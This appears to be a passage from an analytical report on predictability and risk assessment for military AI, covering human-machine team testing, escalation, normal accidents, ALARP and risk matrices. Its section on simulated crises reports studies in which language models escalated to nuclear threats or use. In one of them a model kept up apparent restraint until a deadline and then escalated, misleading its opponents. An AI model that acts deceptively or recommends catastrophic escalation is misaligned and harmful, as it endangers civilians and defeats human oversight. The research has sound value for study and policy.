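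Conn and Bode (2025) complain in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* that the debate about responsibility has concentrated on the moment of use and neglected the human decisions before it. On that view, looking at the whole team may help investigators find who is at fault. An official's decision to cut the soldiers' training from a month to a week would never appear in a test report on the component, but it could easily lower *r*.

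Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that nobody can judge a weapon's reliability apart from its user and context. Even the chance that a rifle will jam depends on whether it is used in a forest or a sandy desert, and on whether the soldier cleans it. A trained marine in the desert may get better results from a rifle than a random person in a laboratory. An autonomous weapon also needs people to maintain it, load it and deal with faults and jamming, and their skill affects how well it works. Wood concludes that one should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task in the hands of a given user. He directs this against critics who reject autonomous weapons in general as unreliable, but it applies equally to sellers who call a system reliable because it scored well in a laboratory.

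Wood also claims that a system must be predictable to be reliable, and that reliability therefore depends on the user, as predictability does. But a rifle that jams rarely and at random is still reliable, so this argument holds only if predicting means knowing roughly how often the system will fail. His examples of sand and maintenance better support the conclusion that reliability depends on the user.

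Manufacturers may use Wood's argument as an excuse. He discusses missiles that home in on the strongest radio source and so may hit a civilian transmitter. He regards this as predictable misbehaviour and blames the people who used the missile in the wrong place. That seems fair when everyone understands how the missile behaves, but it would be unfair to blame a soldier with a week's training for the behaviour of a component that, without anyone realising, has learned to recognise mud. The component's own test results are still useful, even though its behaviour depends on context. Every user benefits from knowing how it performs in snow, just as every soldier benefits from knowing how often a rifle jams in sand.

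Testing a team takes more work than testing a component, but the work may be manageable. If a soldier's true rejection rate is 80%, an army needs to show that soldier around 100 wrong flags to measure the rate to within about eight percentage points. Repeating this for each of 40 soldiers at two levels of workload and with two screen designs takes 16,000 wrong flags, mixed with roughly as many correct ones. At half a minute per flag, the whole test takes about 267 hours, or less than seven hours per soldier.

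Making the test realistic is harder. Soldiers in a test know that somebody has planted mistakes and that nobody will die if they miss one, so they will probably look more carefully than they would after many quiet nights on deployment. Supervisors could slip wrong flags into the real stream without warning, much as airports show their baggage screeners pictures of fake weapons. But the engineers would then have to be certain that approving a planted flag could never launch a real attack. The army would also have to repeat at least part of the exercise whenever the company changed the component or the screen.

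## Effects on conflict and society

Even if the army gets all of this right and every flag the soldier passes on is correct, the vehicle component may still be unpredictable under the broadest definition. Under that definition, a system is predictable only if someone can foresee its wider consequences: whether it makes a war more likely, what it does to civilians' lives and rights, how it changes the way institutions decide, and how adversaries respond. This is the broadest scope in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, which involves predicting a whole "ecosystem" of people and machines.

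### What a well-tested component can set off

Escalation is a sequence of increasingly forceful moves between opponents, and it can begin with a correct result. In a hypothetical case, a country's neighbour holds an exercise near their shared border every spring with 200 military vehicles. The country's army analysts have always counted about 80 by eye, because the rest are hidden under trees.

1. The army switches to the component, which finds 190 of the 200, exactly the promised 95%.
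2. The yearly chart jumps from 80 vehicles to 190.
3. A minister sees the chart without the note about the new counting method, and concludes that the neighbour has more than doubled its force.
4. The minister sends two brigades to the border.
5. The neighbour, which has changed nothing, sees the brigades and mobilises.

By the fifth step the minister's fear looks justified. A test of the component would have found nothing to repair.

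Harm to civilians can depend on how errors are distributed, which the error rate on a data sheet does not show. Suppose soldiers in the town stop and search every flagged vehicle, and the component wrongly flags 1% of the 990 civilian vehicles that pass each day. If the errors are random, a given vehicle has a 26% chance of being stopped at least once in 30 days (1 − 0.99³⁰). If the component always mistakes the same ten farm lorries for army ones, soldiers stop the same ten families every day and no other civilians. Those families may give up driving to the market or the clinic.

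*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a UNIDIR report (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), describes errors that fall on particular groups. A surveillance system whose training data contained mostly male combatants may mistake a civilian man for a combatant. An intelligence system may treat people who carry weapons as a threat in places where carrying them is an accepted custom.

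Institutions change more slowly. An army that is pleased with the component may move its photo analysts to other work. Five years later, few officers may be able to count vehicles in a picture well enough to notice that the component has got worse. Adversaries adapt too. Besides hiding, an enemy who learns that the component ignores bread vans may start carrying ammunition in them. The army then tells its soldiers to distrust bread vans, which puts the civilians who drive them in more danger.

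### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow offered an explanation of why tests of a system's parts may not reveal how the whole will behave. He published *Normal Accidents* in 1984, partly in response to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In his theory, a system has complex interactions when its parts affect one another in ways that the operators cannot follow, and it is tightly coupled when one step leads to the next with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. According to the summary in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), Perrow held that any system with both properties will inevitably have an accident.

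*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that a "normal" failure, which need not be frequent, is one of the behaviours available to the system, and that the designers would probably have removed it had they foreseen it. The paper also draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argues that accidents can occur even when no component has failed.

The border crisis has both properties. The component, the old chart, the minister's briefing and the neighbour's exercise interact, but no tester had a reason to try them together. Testing every combination is rarely possible. Ten parts with three settings each need 30 tests if engineers test the settings one at a time, but they have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Coupling depends on how the army arranges its work. Someone may ask why the count has jumped if it goes to a weekly meeting, but nobody will if it automatically raises the alert level within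 ten minutes.

Simple arithmetic shows how two rules that look harmless separately can be dangerous together. Suppose army A answers every 100 new vehicles on the other side with 80 of its own, so *a* = 0.8, and army B answers every 100 with 110, so *b* = 1.1. If A sends 100 vehicles by mistake, B sends 110, A sends 88 more, and so on. A's total is

$$100\left(1 + ab + (ab)^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{100}{1 - ab} \approx 833$$

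If B's figure is 1.3 instead, *ab* is 1.04 and the sum has no limit. A's engineers can test their own rule as often as they like, and it will always look calming, because A sends fewer vehicles than it sees. Whether the crisis settles depends on the product, half of which belongs to the enemy. (Real armies run out of vehicles, and real leaders can telephone each other.)

Persi Paoli and colleagues discuss a "flash war", in which AI systems on two sides react to each other before commanders can step in. They also warn that AI components can produce new failure modes once engineers build them into larger "systems of systems".

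One limit of Perrow's theory is that it gives no timeframe for "inevitable" accidents, so a system that has run safely for 30 years does not refute it. The theory also covers fewer disasters than people tend to assume. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that Perrow did not count the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* or Chernobyl as normal accidents. He attributed them to serious management failures, which someone could presumably have noticed in time.

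Other researchers, including Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run dangerous technology and manage to avoid accidents. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, builds on their work and argues that people and AI in high-risk uses must together function as such an organisation. This requirement falls more on the army than on the software company. Perrow's followers would answer that organisations face a dilemma. If each district commander decides, the coupling is looser but there are more interactions. If every decision goes to the capital, there are fewer interactions but a mistake spreads everywhere at once.

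Calling something a complex system therefore doesn't establish that it will fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI system has to describe the actual interactions. Describing them takes five lines for the border case, but it could take months for a real command network, and the description would probably be secret.

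### Language models in simulated crises

Real crises are too rare to test AI systems on, so researchers simulate them. Most recent work uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Defence ministries have begun to use these models for analysis and planning.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, each side forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000 on a scale the models could not see.

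GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, the median of its highest scores was 175, roughly the level of nuclear posturing, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, the median was 900, above a threat of strategic nuclear strikes, and it won six of eight games. Its opponents predicted restraint based on its earlier behaviour and kept doing so until the last turn. An evaluator who had watched only the games without a deadline would probably have predicted restraint too. The deadline introduced a distribution shift, as snow did for the vehicle component.

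The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more forceful one. Only the side that had the accident was told about it. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases involved GPT-5.2, and Payne attributes them in his main text to accidents that pushed already extreme choices to the top of the scale, but he describes them in some footnotes as the model's own choice. No model picked any of the eight options for making a concession in any of the 21 games.

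The study included only 21 games, and the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the story. The models also received character descriptions, including one of a risk-tolerant leader, and played a game that somebody would win. No people played for comparison. The results are good evidence that a model's restraint in one setting may not carry over to another, but they are poor evidence of how often a real crisis would go nuclear.

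*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used far more data and a simpler task. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country the model advised and how they framed the situation, which gave 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, making 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons.

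The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for the model ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended actual use in under 2% of its answers. The share also varied with the country being advised, averaging 31% across the models for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The researchers do not call this a bias, since some countries' real doctrines rely more on early nuclear threats.

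All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, but even a model that picked the same option 85% of the time would give five identical answers only 44% of the time. A more serious result is that, on 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asks once cannot tell whether a second attempt would produce a different answer.

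Consistent advice could still be unsafe. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of cases.

Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were multiple choice, in English, and had no correct answers, and that they had no human experts for comparison. In a smaller check that allowed models to reject all the listed options, they did so in 19% of escalation answers. Jensen and colleagues also note that the findings apply only to the model versions tested, and companies replace models every few months.

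Some researchers think such results have caused too much alarm. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of a 2024 wargame by Rivera and colleagues in which every model tested had escalated. One small model, Mistral-7B, played eight countries over 14 simulated days. The researchers scored each country's actions, with nuclear actions scoring highest, and tested two simple changes. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to write down ways of de-escalating before it acted cut the score by 57%. Lowering the temperature also made the model more predictable, narrowing the range of scores from about 1–12 to about 1–5.

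With the de-escalation prompt, there were no nuclear actions. But each setting had only ten games, so the true rate could still be as high as about 26% per game at the 95% confidence level. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, so the prompt might simply have made them passive. GPT-5.2's losses without a deadline suggest that passivity can lead to defeat. Elbaum and Panter's result shows that users can shift a model's average behaviour quite easily, but it does not refute the claim in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model's military decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation.

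None of these simulations included the people who would receive the advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so a model's effect in practice depends on how its suggestions change what those humans do.

### Decisions to go to war

Erskine's 2025 report to the UN Secretary-General, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, collects policy advice from members of a project on AI in decisions to start a war. She led the two-and-a-half-year project at the Australian National University. The members expect machines to displace human judgement, which could lead to escalation. They also expect automation bias and opaque systems that weaken the legitimacy of decisions, and they expect AI to worsen existing faults in how organisations decide.

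Erskine's own contribution is about what she calls "predicted permissibility". Whether a war would be lawful is a matter of judgement, and informed people disagree about it. Even when its answer isn't wrong, a program that gives a single answer with more confidence than the question allows can make the war look more permissible than it is, which may weaken norms of restraint.

Ashley Deeks, a law professor, lists unintended interactions between two AI systems among the possible causes of error. She suggests that Australia and its closest intelligence allies test their systems against each other, both as partners and as opponents. Such tests would measure the product *ab* from the earlier example, but only for allies' systems, because an enemy will not provide its own for testing. She also thinks that adversaries may forgive a human mistake more readily than a machine's, so the same wrong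 strike could provoke a stronger response if a machine caused it.

Neil Renic recommends leaving some slack in these decisions, or in Perrow's terms, loosening the coupling. But Osonde Osoba describes a hypothetical case in which slow review procedures weaken deterrence because the state takes too long to respond. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes see a possible benefit, arguing that AI could help leaders in a nuclear crisis recognise that their opponent is acting out of fear. Most of these claims rest on reasoning rather than measurement, which is hard to avoid because hardly anyone outside government can observe such decisions.

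Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, look at the people who fit an AI system into an existing organisation. These integrators stand between developers, who often know little about politics or war, and users, who often know little about the technology. In the border crisis, an integrator should have made sure the minister's chart carried a warning about the new counting method. But a minister can overrule or dismiss integrators, and some integrators may keep their worries to themselves.

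The paper compares AI advice on war with cryptography. Users of a code know what they want from it, and they can find out when it fails. In 1942 the Americans sent a fake message about a water shortage on Midway, and the Japanese repeated it using their codeword for the island, which confirmed that Midway was the target of their coming attack. The Japanese learned the consequences when they lost the battle. By contrast, if a government launches a pre-emptive strike because an AI system classifies troop movements as preparation for an attack, nobody will ever know whether the attack would have come.

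This is a serious problem for any measure of predictability. The formula for ℚ compares a forecast with the real outcome *v*, but there is no *v* when the government acts on the warning. Events show whether the warning was right only if the government waits, so a record of the system's accuracy can come only from those occasions. Müller and colleagues add that each decision for war typically concerns a new enemy and that there are few past decisions to learn from. Normal user testing is also hard when the users are a handful of powerful people who leave office every few years.

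### Whether the definition covers too much

A critic could object that a definition of predictability that counts distant consequences is too broad to be useful. Nobody who saw the first aeroplane in 1903 could have foreseen the Battle of Midway, which aircraft carriers decided 39 years later. By this definition the aeroplane was unpredictable, and so were the lorry and the telephone. The definition would not help a ministry choose between two suppliers, because both suppliers' systems would count as unpredictable.

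The objection holds if the definition covers every effect without limit. One remedy is to specify in advance which effects count. "Will the neighbour mobilise?" has an answer that someone can check, unlike "What will this do to regional stability?" But whoever writes the list will leave out normal accidents, which by their nature nobody anticipates.

Another option is to set a time limit. If a forecaster has an 80% chance of getting each step in a chain right, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting five in a row right is only 33%, so a shorter chain is easier to predict. But how far away an event is in time is only a rough guide to how hard it is to predict. A 30-day limit would include whether a minister will read a footnote tomorrow but exclude whether analysts will lose their skills over five years without practice, which is easier to foresee.

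A third remedy is to count only what a competent assessor could have foreseen at the time. This fits how people usually assign blame, since an official can be held responsible for a risk that a careful colleague would have spotted. Nearly everything looks foreseeable after a disaster, so to guard against hindsight the ministry could ask several assessors for independent written forecasts before it deploys the system. If their estimates of the chance that the neighbour will mobilise within 30 days run from 2% to 6%, they broadly agree, though they could all be wrong. If the estimates run from 5% to 60%, the ministry has learned that the people it relies on cannot foresee the consequence.

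Together, these limits make predictability useful again for telling good arrangements from bad ones. The same component, with the same 95% and 1% figures, could have the narrow spread of estimates when its counts go to a weekly meeting and the wide spread when they trigger an automatic alert. The comparison is between ways of using the component, and most of the danger in the border case came from how it was used.

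A clearer definition would limit "predictability" to the behaviour of the system and its users, and treat effects on conflict and society as a matter for impact assessment. Engineers would know what they had to prove, and a company could not fail a test because of how a foreign minister reacted. These are considerable advantages, but the wider effects would be just as hard to forecast under the new name. A ministry that has already certified a system as "predictable" may also treat the impact assessment as a formality.

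The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises policymakers to concentrate on what they can shape rather than what they can predict perfectly. In the border case, the army could easily follow this advice by running the old and new counting methods side by side for one spring. It would then have both numbers before the minister saw either.

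## How the definition changes a risk assessment

Assessors usually measure a risk by multiplying how likely a harm is by how bad it would be. If a munition has a 2% chance of killing all 30 people on a bus, the expected number of deaths is 0.6. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, apply the same idea to AI models in engineering. They add up the harm over every situation *s* that a model may meet and every output *o* that it may give:

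$$R = \sum_{s}\sum_{o} \Pr(s)\times\Pr(o\mid s)\times I(s,o)$$

Pr(*s*) is how often situation *s* arises, Pr(*o* | *s*) is how often the model gives output *o* in that situation, and *I* is the resulting harm, with benefits counted as negative harm.

The data sheet for the vehicle component gives only Pr(*o* | *s*), such as the 1% chance of a flag when the vehicle is civilian. The mix of vehicles, Pr(*s*), depends on where the component is used. The harm, *I*, depends on what the soldier and the officer do with a flag, and if the assessment includes effects on other states, *I* also depends on a chain of uncertain events. With a narrow definition of predictability, an assessor can therefore calculate a failure rate but not a risk. Di Francesco and colleagues point out that even an unreliable model poses no risk, beyond the cost of developing it, if nobody uses its outputs.

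Suppose a ministry refuses any use in which it expects more than one attack in five to hit a civilian vehicle. (This limit is invented, and the law of armed conflict contains no such quota.) Under this limit, the results from the earlier sections lead to different decisions.

| What someone has to predict | Result for the vehicle component | Decision under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Performance against the tests | 1% of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged | None, because this is not a share of attacks |
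| Attacks over the depot, nobody checking | 0.5 wrong attacks, 1% of the total | Deploy |
| Attacks over the town, nobody checking | 9.9 wrong attacks a day, 51% of the total | Refuse |
| Attacks over the town, a soldier checking | 2.0 to 6.9 wrong attacks a day, 19% to 45% of the total | Deploy with a careful soldier, refuse with a hurried one |
| A neighbour's reaction to the army's counts | 2–6% chance of mobilisation with a weekly meeting, 5–60% with an automatic alert | The limit does not apply |

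The software is the same in every row. An official who sees only the first row has no basis for treating the depot and the town differently. The approval for the careful soldier also depends on how many military vehicles are in the town. If there are five instead of ten, about 32% of the attacks will hit civilian vehicles, and the ministry should refuse.

Di Francesco and colleagues found a similar dependence on the mix of cases in a peaceful setting. They trained an image classifier to find defects in X-ray pictures of welds, then compared three ways of using it. An inspector could check every picture, the classifier could work alone, or it could pass its most worrying findings to the inspector. For a sound weld, the inspector costs £350 and the mixed arrangement about £44. For a cracked weld, the inspector and the repair together cost £1,350, against about £3,440 for the mixed arrangement,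 because the classifier sometimes passes a crack that later causes a failure. If the three types of defect are equally common, the mixed arrangement is cheaper than the inspector only when more than about 84.5% of the welds are sound. Someone who knew everything about the classifier but nothing about the welds could not say which to choose. (The comparison assumes an inspector who never makes a mistake, which the researchers admit is unrealistic.)

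### Reducing risk as far as practicable

Taddeo and colleagues would adapt ALARP, the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, to human-machine teams. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, explained the approach in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended a method for nuclear power stations to other hazards. Applied to a team, it would work roughly like this:

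1. Assessors describe the team, its task and its surroundings. Here that means the component, the soldier, the officer's orders and the town.
2. They estimate how often the team will cause harm that nobody intended, and how serious the harm will be.
3. They decide whether the risk is unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. An unacceptable risk rules out the use whatever its benefits, unless the army can change the arrangement enough to make the risk tolerable.
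4. If the risk is tolerable, the army adopts each further safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.
5. Once the remaining risk is so low that further measures would fail that test, the army keeps monitoring it in case it rises.

HSE also expects controls to meet at least the standard of good practice, whatever the risk estimate. An army therefore could not skip training its soldiers just because the estimated risk was low.

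Taddeo and colleagues add that the higher the impact of the decisions a system supports, the lower the acceptable risk threshold should be. This counts impact twice, since the size of the harm is already part of the risk, but much safety regulation does so deliberately. HSE, for example, gives extra weight to hazards that could cause severe harm in a single event, such as a major explosion in a built-up area.

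The definition of predictability matters most in step 4, because it determines which safety measures the assessors consider. Suppose the soldier over the town is hurried, and adding a second soldier would give both time to check properly, preventing about five wrong attacks a day. No army could plausibly call the cost of one more soldier grossly disproportionate. But an assessor with a narrow definition would not consider this measure, because it doesn't change the component's error rate. The assessor would ask the company for better software, hear that an improvement would cost hundreds of millions, and record that the risk was already as low as reasonably practicable.

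This is a strong argument for assessing the team. Taddeo and colleagues do not claim that ALARP would be enough, and they also want further policy, guidance and training. A more basic difficulty is HSE's definition of a "tolerable" risk as one that society as a whole is willing to live with to secure certain benefits. In the town, the army gets the benefit while the civilians bear the risk. When a British regulator balances the interests of a factory's neighbours against those of its owner, it at least answers to both through the same parliament.

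HSE said in June 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

### When the probability is poorly known

Assessors can easily place a risk in one of three categories when they have a good estimate of it. For cases where they lack one, *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) describes a window of variation around the estimate. Safety engineers worry about the upper part of this window, which may reach into the unacceptable region even if the estimate does not. An intelligent adversary can also make the real risk substantially higher than the experts' estimate.

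When a component has a small test set, statistical methods can estimate how much the uncertainty adds to the expected cost of using it. Di Francesco and colleagues' classifier recognised all 60 test pictures of welds whose metal had not reached through the joint. They still gave it a 1 in 64 chance of passing such a weld as sound, because their method starts with one imaginary picture for each of the four possible answers. With an average failure cost of about £97,500, that chance adds about £1,500 to the expected cost of each such weld, which is enough to make the inspector the cheaper choice. Starting with half an imaginary picture for each answer, another common convention, would roughly halve the added cost, and the test results are consistent with either estimate.

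No such method exists for the neighbour's reaction at the border, because there are no 60 comparable crises to count. For such cases, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. Forecasts of 2% to 6% all fall in a band from 1% to 10%, while forecasts of 5% to 60% span two bands, so even coarse bands would distinguish the weekly meeting from the automatic alert. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* treats the three ALARP categories as covering all risks, whether or not they can be quantified.

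HSE distinguishes between uncertainty and ignorance. Under uncertainty, assessors know which factors matter but not how likely or how serious the effects are. Under ignorance, they are unaware of some of the factors. HSE's remedy for ignorance is to involve many disciplines and show outsiders the reasoning early, which is hard when the weapon is secret.

HSE's policy is to take precautions when there is good reason to expect serious harm but too much uncertainty to evaluate it. Assessors write credible scenarios, from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one, and choose controls as if each were going to happen. They may assume, for example, that a suspected carcinogen does cause cancer. In the border case, they could assume that the minister will misread the chart. They would then print the new counting method across the top of it.

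A wide range of estimates doesn't always affect the decision. Suppose a border crisis would cost £50 million even without fighting, and that running the old and new counts side by side for a spring would prevent it for £200,000. The expected loss is £2.5 million at a 5% chance of a crisis and £30 million at 60%, so the measure is worth paying for either way. But if preventing the crisis required a new command system costing £10 million, the estimate would matter. The system is clearly worth buying at 60%, but at 5% it costs four times the expected loss, and officials would have to decide whether that is grossly disproportionate.

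Di Francesco and colleagues turn this into a rule for testing. They calculate that a perfect test of the classifier would be worth at most £5,107 for 100 of the incompletely joined welds. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no result would change the choice of method. Testing money should therefore go where the result could change a decision, which is not always where the uncertainty is greatest. They also treat the risk as ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth. Under this break-even rule, testing stops earlier than under HSE's test of gross disproportion. That may be reasonable when only money is at stake, but when civilians are at risk, stopping earlier means accepting more deaths.

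Multiplying probability by harm cannot rank risks if the harm has no limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for the most advanced AI models, observes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe makes the risk appear infinite. A chance of one in a billion then gets the same score as a chance of one in two. The paper suggests that ALARP eases the problem, because the person responsible for the risk may find further reductions grossly disproportionate and deploy the system "regardless". That is hard to reconcile with HSE's version of ALARP. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost of preventing it is disproportionate, and an unacceptable risk rules out the activity whatever the benefits.

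### A framework from climate science

Blanchard and colleagues propose a broader assessment for autonomous weapons. They adapt it from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, because both kinds of risk arise from many interacting factors and depend heavily on place. A storm, for instance, does more damage where more people live near the coast and fewer of them have solid houses. The framework has four "determinants" of risk, which for the munition over the town would be as follows:

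- Hazard is the source of possible harm. It includes the component's errors, the size of the warhead, the hours the munition spends in the air and any ability to learn in use.
- Exposure is everything within the hazard's reach, including the 990 civilian vehicles, a bridge or the groundwater. Blanchard and colleagues also include legal principles such as distinction.
- Vulnerability is what makes those exposed easier to harm. Some families have no warning or cannot afford to leave, and some soldiers have too little training.
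- Response is what people have arranged to limit the harm, such as a boundary the munition cannot cross, a remote shutdown or an outside audit.

A narrow definition of predictability covers only part of the hazard. The framework also includes harm from weapons that work perfectly. Blanchard and colleagues cite research on drones in places like Afghanistan and Pakistan, where the drones' constant presence distressed civilians and could keep children away from school.

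The factors can interact in three ways. They aggregate when independent factors each add to the risk, compound when one makes another worse, and cascade when one sets off the next, as in the border crisis. Compounding can add much more risk than aggregation. Suppose unfamiliar streets double the component's rate of wrong flags to 2%, or 19.8 a day. If a careful soldier still rejects 80% of them, wrong attacks rise from 2.0 to 4.0 a day. But if the extra flags leave the soldier so little time that he rejects only 30%, wrong attacks rise to 13.9. Anyone who tested the component and the soldier separately would have expected 4.0.

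Blanchard and colleagues also count risks from outside the weapon, such as political pressure to deploy it before testing is complete, and risks from regulation. For example, an overly strict rule could keep an army from using a weapon that would have spared civilians.

They then combine likelihood and severity in a matrix, which they offer as a starting point.

| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
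|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

Suppose assessors call an attack on a civilian vehicle "serious". With nobody checking, the chance of at least one such attack is about 39% at the depot (a high risk) and almost 100% in the town (an extreme risk). A careful soldier cuts the town's wrong attacks from 9.9 to 2.0 a day, but the chance of at least one is still 86%, so the rating doesn't change. At the depot, the same soldier lowers the chance to about 10%. The risk is then rated "negligible" on the matrix, a word few people would use for a one in ten chance of attacking a civilian by mistake.

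Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge criticisms of risk matrices and mention continuous scales as one remedy. Because they worry that different assessors will rate the same weapon differently, they want assessors to state how strong the knowledge behind each rating is. Signs of strong knowledge include relevant data, sound assumptions and agreement among experts. In their example, a wrong attack falls in the lowest likelihood band, but the knowledge behind that rating is weak. It may therefore count as much as an enemy's manipulation of the weapon, which falls in the next band up and is backed by strong knowledge.

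This step matters most for the broad definition. Suppose that when the counts trigger an automatic alert, forecasts of a mobilisation range from 5% to 60%, with a middle estimate of 15%. For a major harm, a 15% likelihood gives a low risk. But the wide range shows that the knowledge is weak, and moving the estimate up one band makes the risk high. With a weekly meeting instead of an automatic alert, the forecasts range only from 2% to 6%, and the risk stays low.

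The matrix also shows that predictability differs from likelihood. In the town, the munition is almost certain to hit a civilian vehicle, which makes that harm highly predictable, and the rating is extreme. Poor predictability counts in the assessment mainly as weak knowledge. Blanchard and colleagues treat predictability as one factor among several, whereas *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues for giving it priority over performance.

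The ICRC recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Blanchard and colleagues reply that this threshold is hard to set because predictability is a matter of degree. They expect neither extreme to arise in practice, because fully predictable systems are simple mechanisms and no army would field a totally unpredictable one. They add that a highly unpredictable weapon or component may be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual impact is negligible. In the matrix, minimal harm is classed as negligible even when it is certain.

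In the town example, whether a given flag is right is as unpredictable as a coin toss. If the flags only decide which photographs an analyst opens first, ten wrong flags a day waste about five minutes, and a ban is unnecessary. But the impact is no longer negligible if the analyst gradually stops opening the unflagged photographs, or if another office starts passing the flags to an artillery unit. Anyone who relies on the exception for negligible impact therefore has to predict how people will use the component, which the narrow definition leaves out.

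The last part of the framework is risk appetite, the amount of risk a community will accept in pursuit of its aims. Blanchard and colleagues use a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

$$W_{x,y} = \frac{I_x \times W_x}{C_y \times W_y}$$

*I*ₓ is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and *C*ᵧ is how important the competing interest, such as national security, is in this case. *W*ₓ and *W*ᵧ are the general weights of the principle and the interest. A high result favours protecting the principle. Suppose the general weights are equal and the military interest scores 2. If the interference scores 4 in the town and 1 at the depot, the results are 2 and 0.5, so the community would refuse the weapon's use in the town and accept it at the depot. A general who scores the military interest in the town at 8 would get 0.5 for the town, the same result the community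 got for the depot.

Blanchard and colleagues don't assign numbers themselves, because they expect people to find any choice arbitrary. They want a forum of armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to choose the numbers, and admit that it is difficult to say who belongs to the "international community" whose risk appetite counts. The formula does make the disagreement visible, because the general has to write down the 8.

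### Whether borrowed safety terms lower the standard

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), by Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argues that people promoting AI have taken over the vocabulary of safety engineering without keeping its standards. The paper draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered quantitative risk analysis. Starr distinguished the risk a society will tolerate from the threshold above which someone must act. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people. He thought engineers in a democracy should calculate risks and let others decide which are acceptable.

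Nobody has agreed on such thresholds for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West say that companies have set their own. One of their examples is the "safety case", traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. The threshold has to exist before anyone can argue that the system meets it, but Khlaaf and Myers West accuse Google DeepMind of deriving its targets from the safety case. They also object to claims that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody defines the phrase or gives a probability for it.

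Engineers rate protective systems by Safety Integrity Level. At the lowest level, a system may fail in 1% to 10% of the cases where it is needed, and at the highest in only 0.001% to 0.01%. If the protective task is to avoid flagging civilian vehicles, the component's 1% failure rate puts it on the border between the two lowest levels. To make its flags in the town as reliable as those at the depot, the rate would have to fall to 0.01%, which just reaches the highest level. All four levels lie inside the lowest band of Blanchard and colleagues' matrix, which treats a failure rate of 10% the same as one of 0.001%. A regulator who adopted the matrix unchanged would therefore have a lower standard, although nobody intended it as one.

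Part of Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism applies to narrow definitions. They reject general benchmarks as evidence of military safety, and compare them to certifying a "generic" vehicle without knowing whether it is meant to fly. A 95% score that isn't tied to a place or task has the same weakness. But they also defend verification, the narrow definition's main tool. Defence testers first verify that a system meets its specification, then validate that it does its job in its real surroundings without unacceptable risk. Verification is useful as long as the specification is based on a threshold that society has accepted, and not on whatever the software scored.

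Broad definitions have a different weakness. A long assessment of "strategic stability" may contain no figure that could justify refusing a weapon. It can also include speculative benefits along with speculative harms. If effects on conflict count, a ministry can claim that deploying the component early will keep it ahead of China, and that benefit may outweigh almost any number of wrong attacks. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise this argument. ALARP offers some protection, because benefits cannot justify an unacceptable risk, but only if someone has decided in advance where "unacceptable" begins. Taddeo and colleagues' proposal would need those limits before it could constrain decisions.

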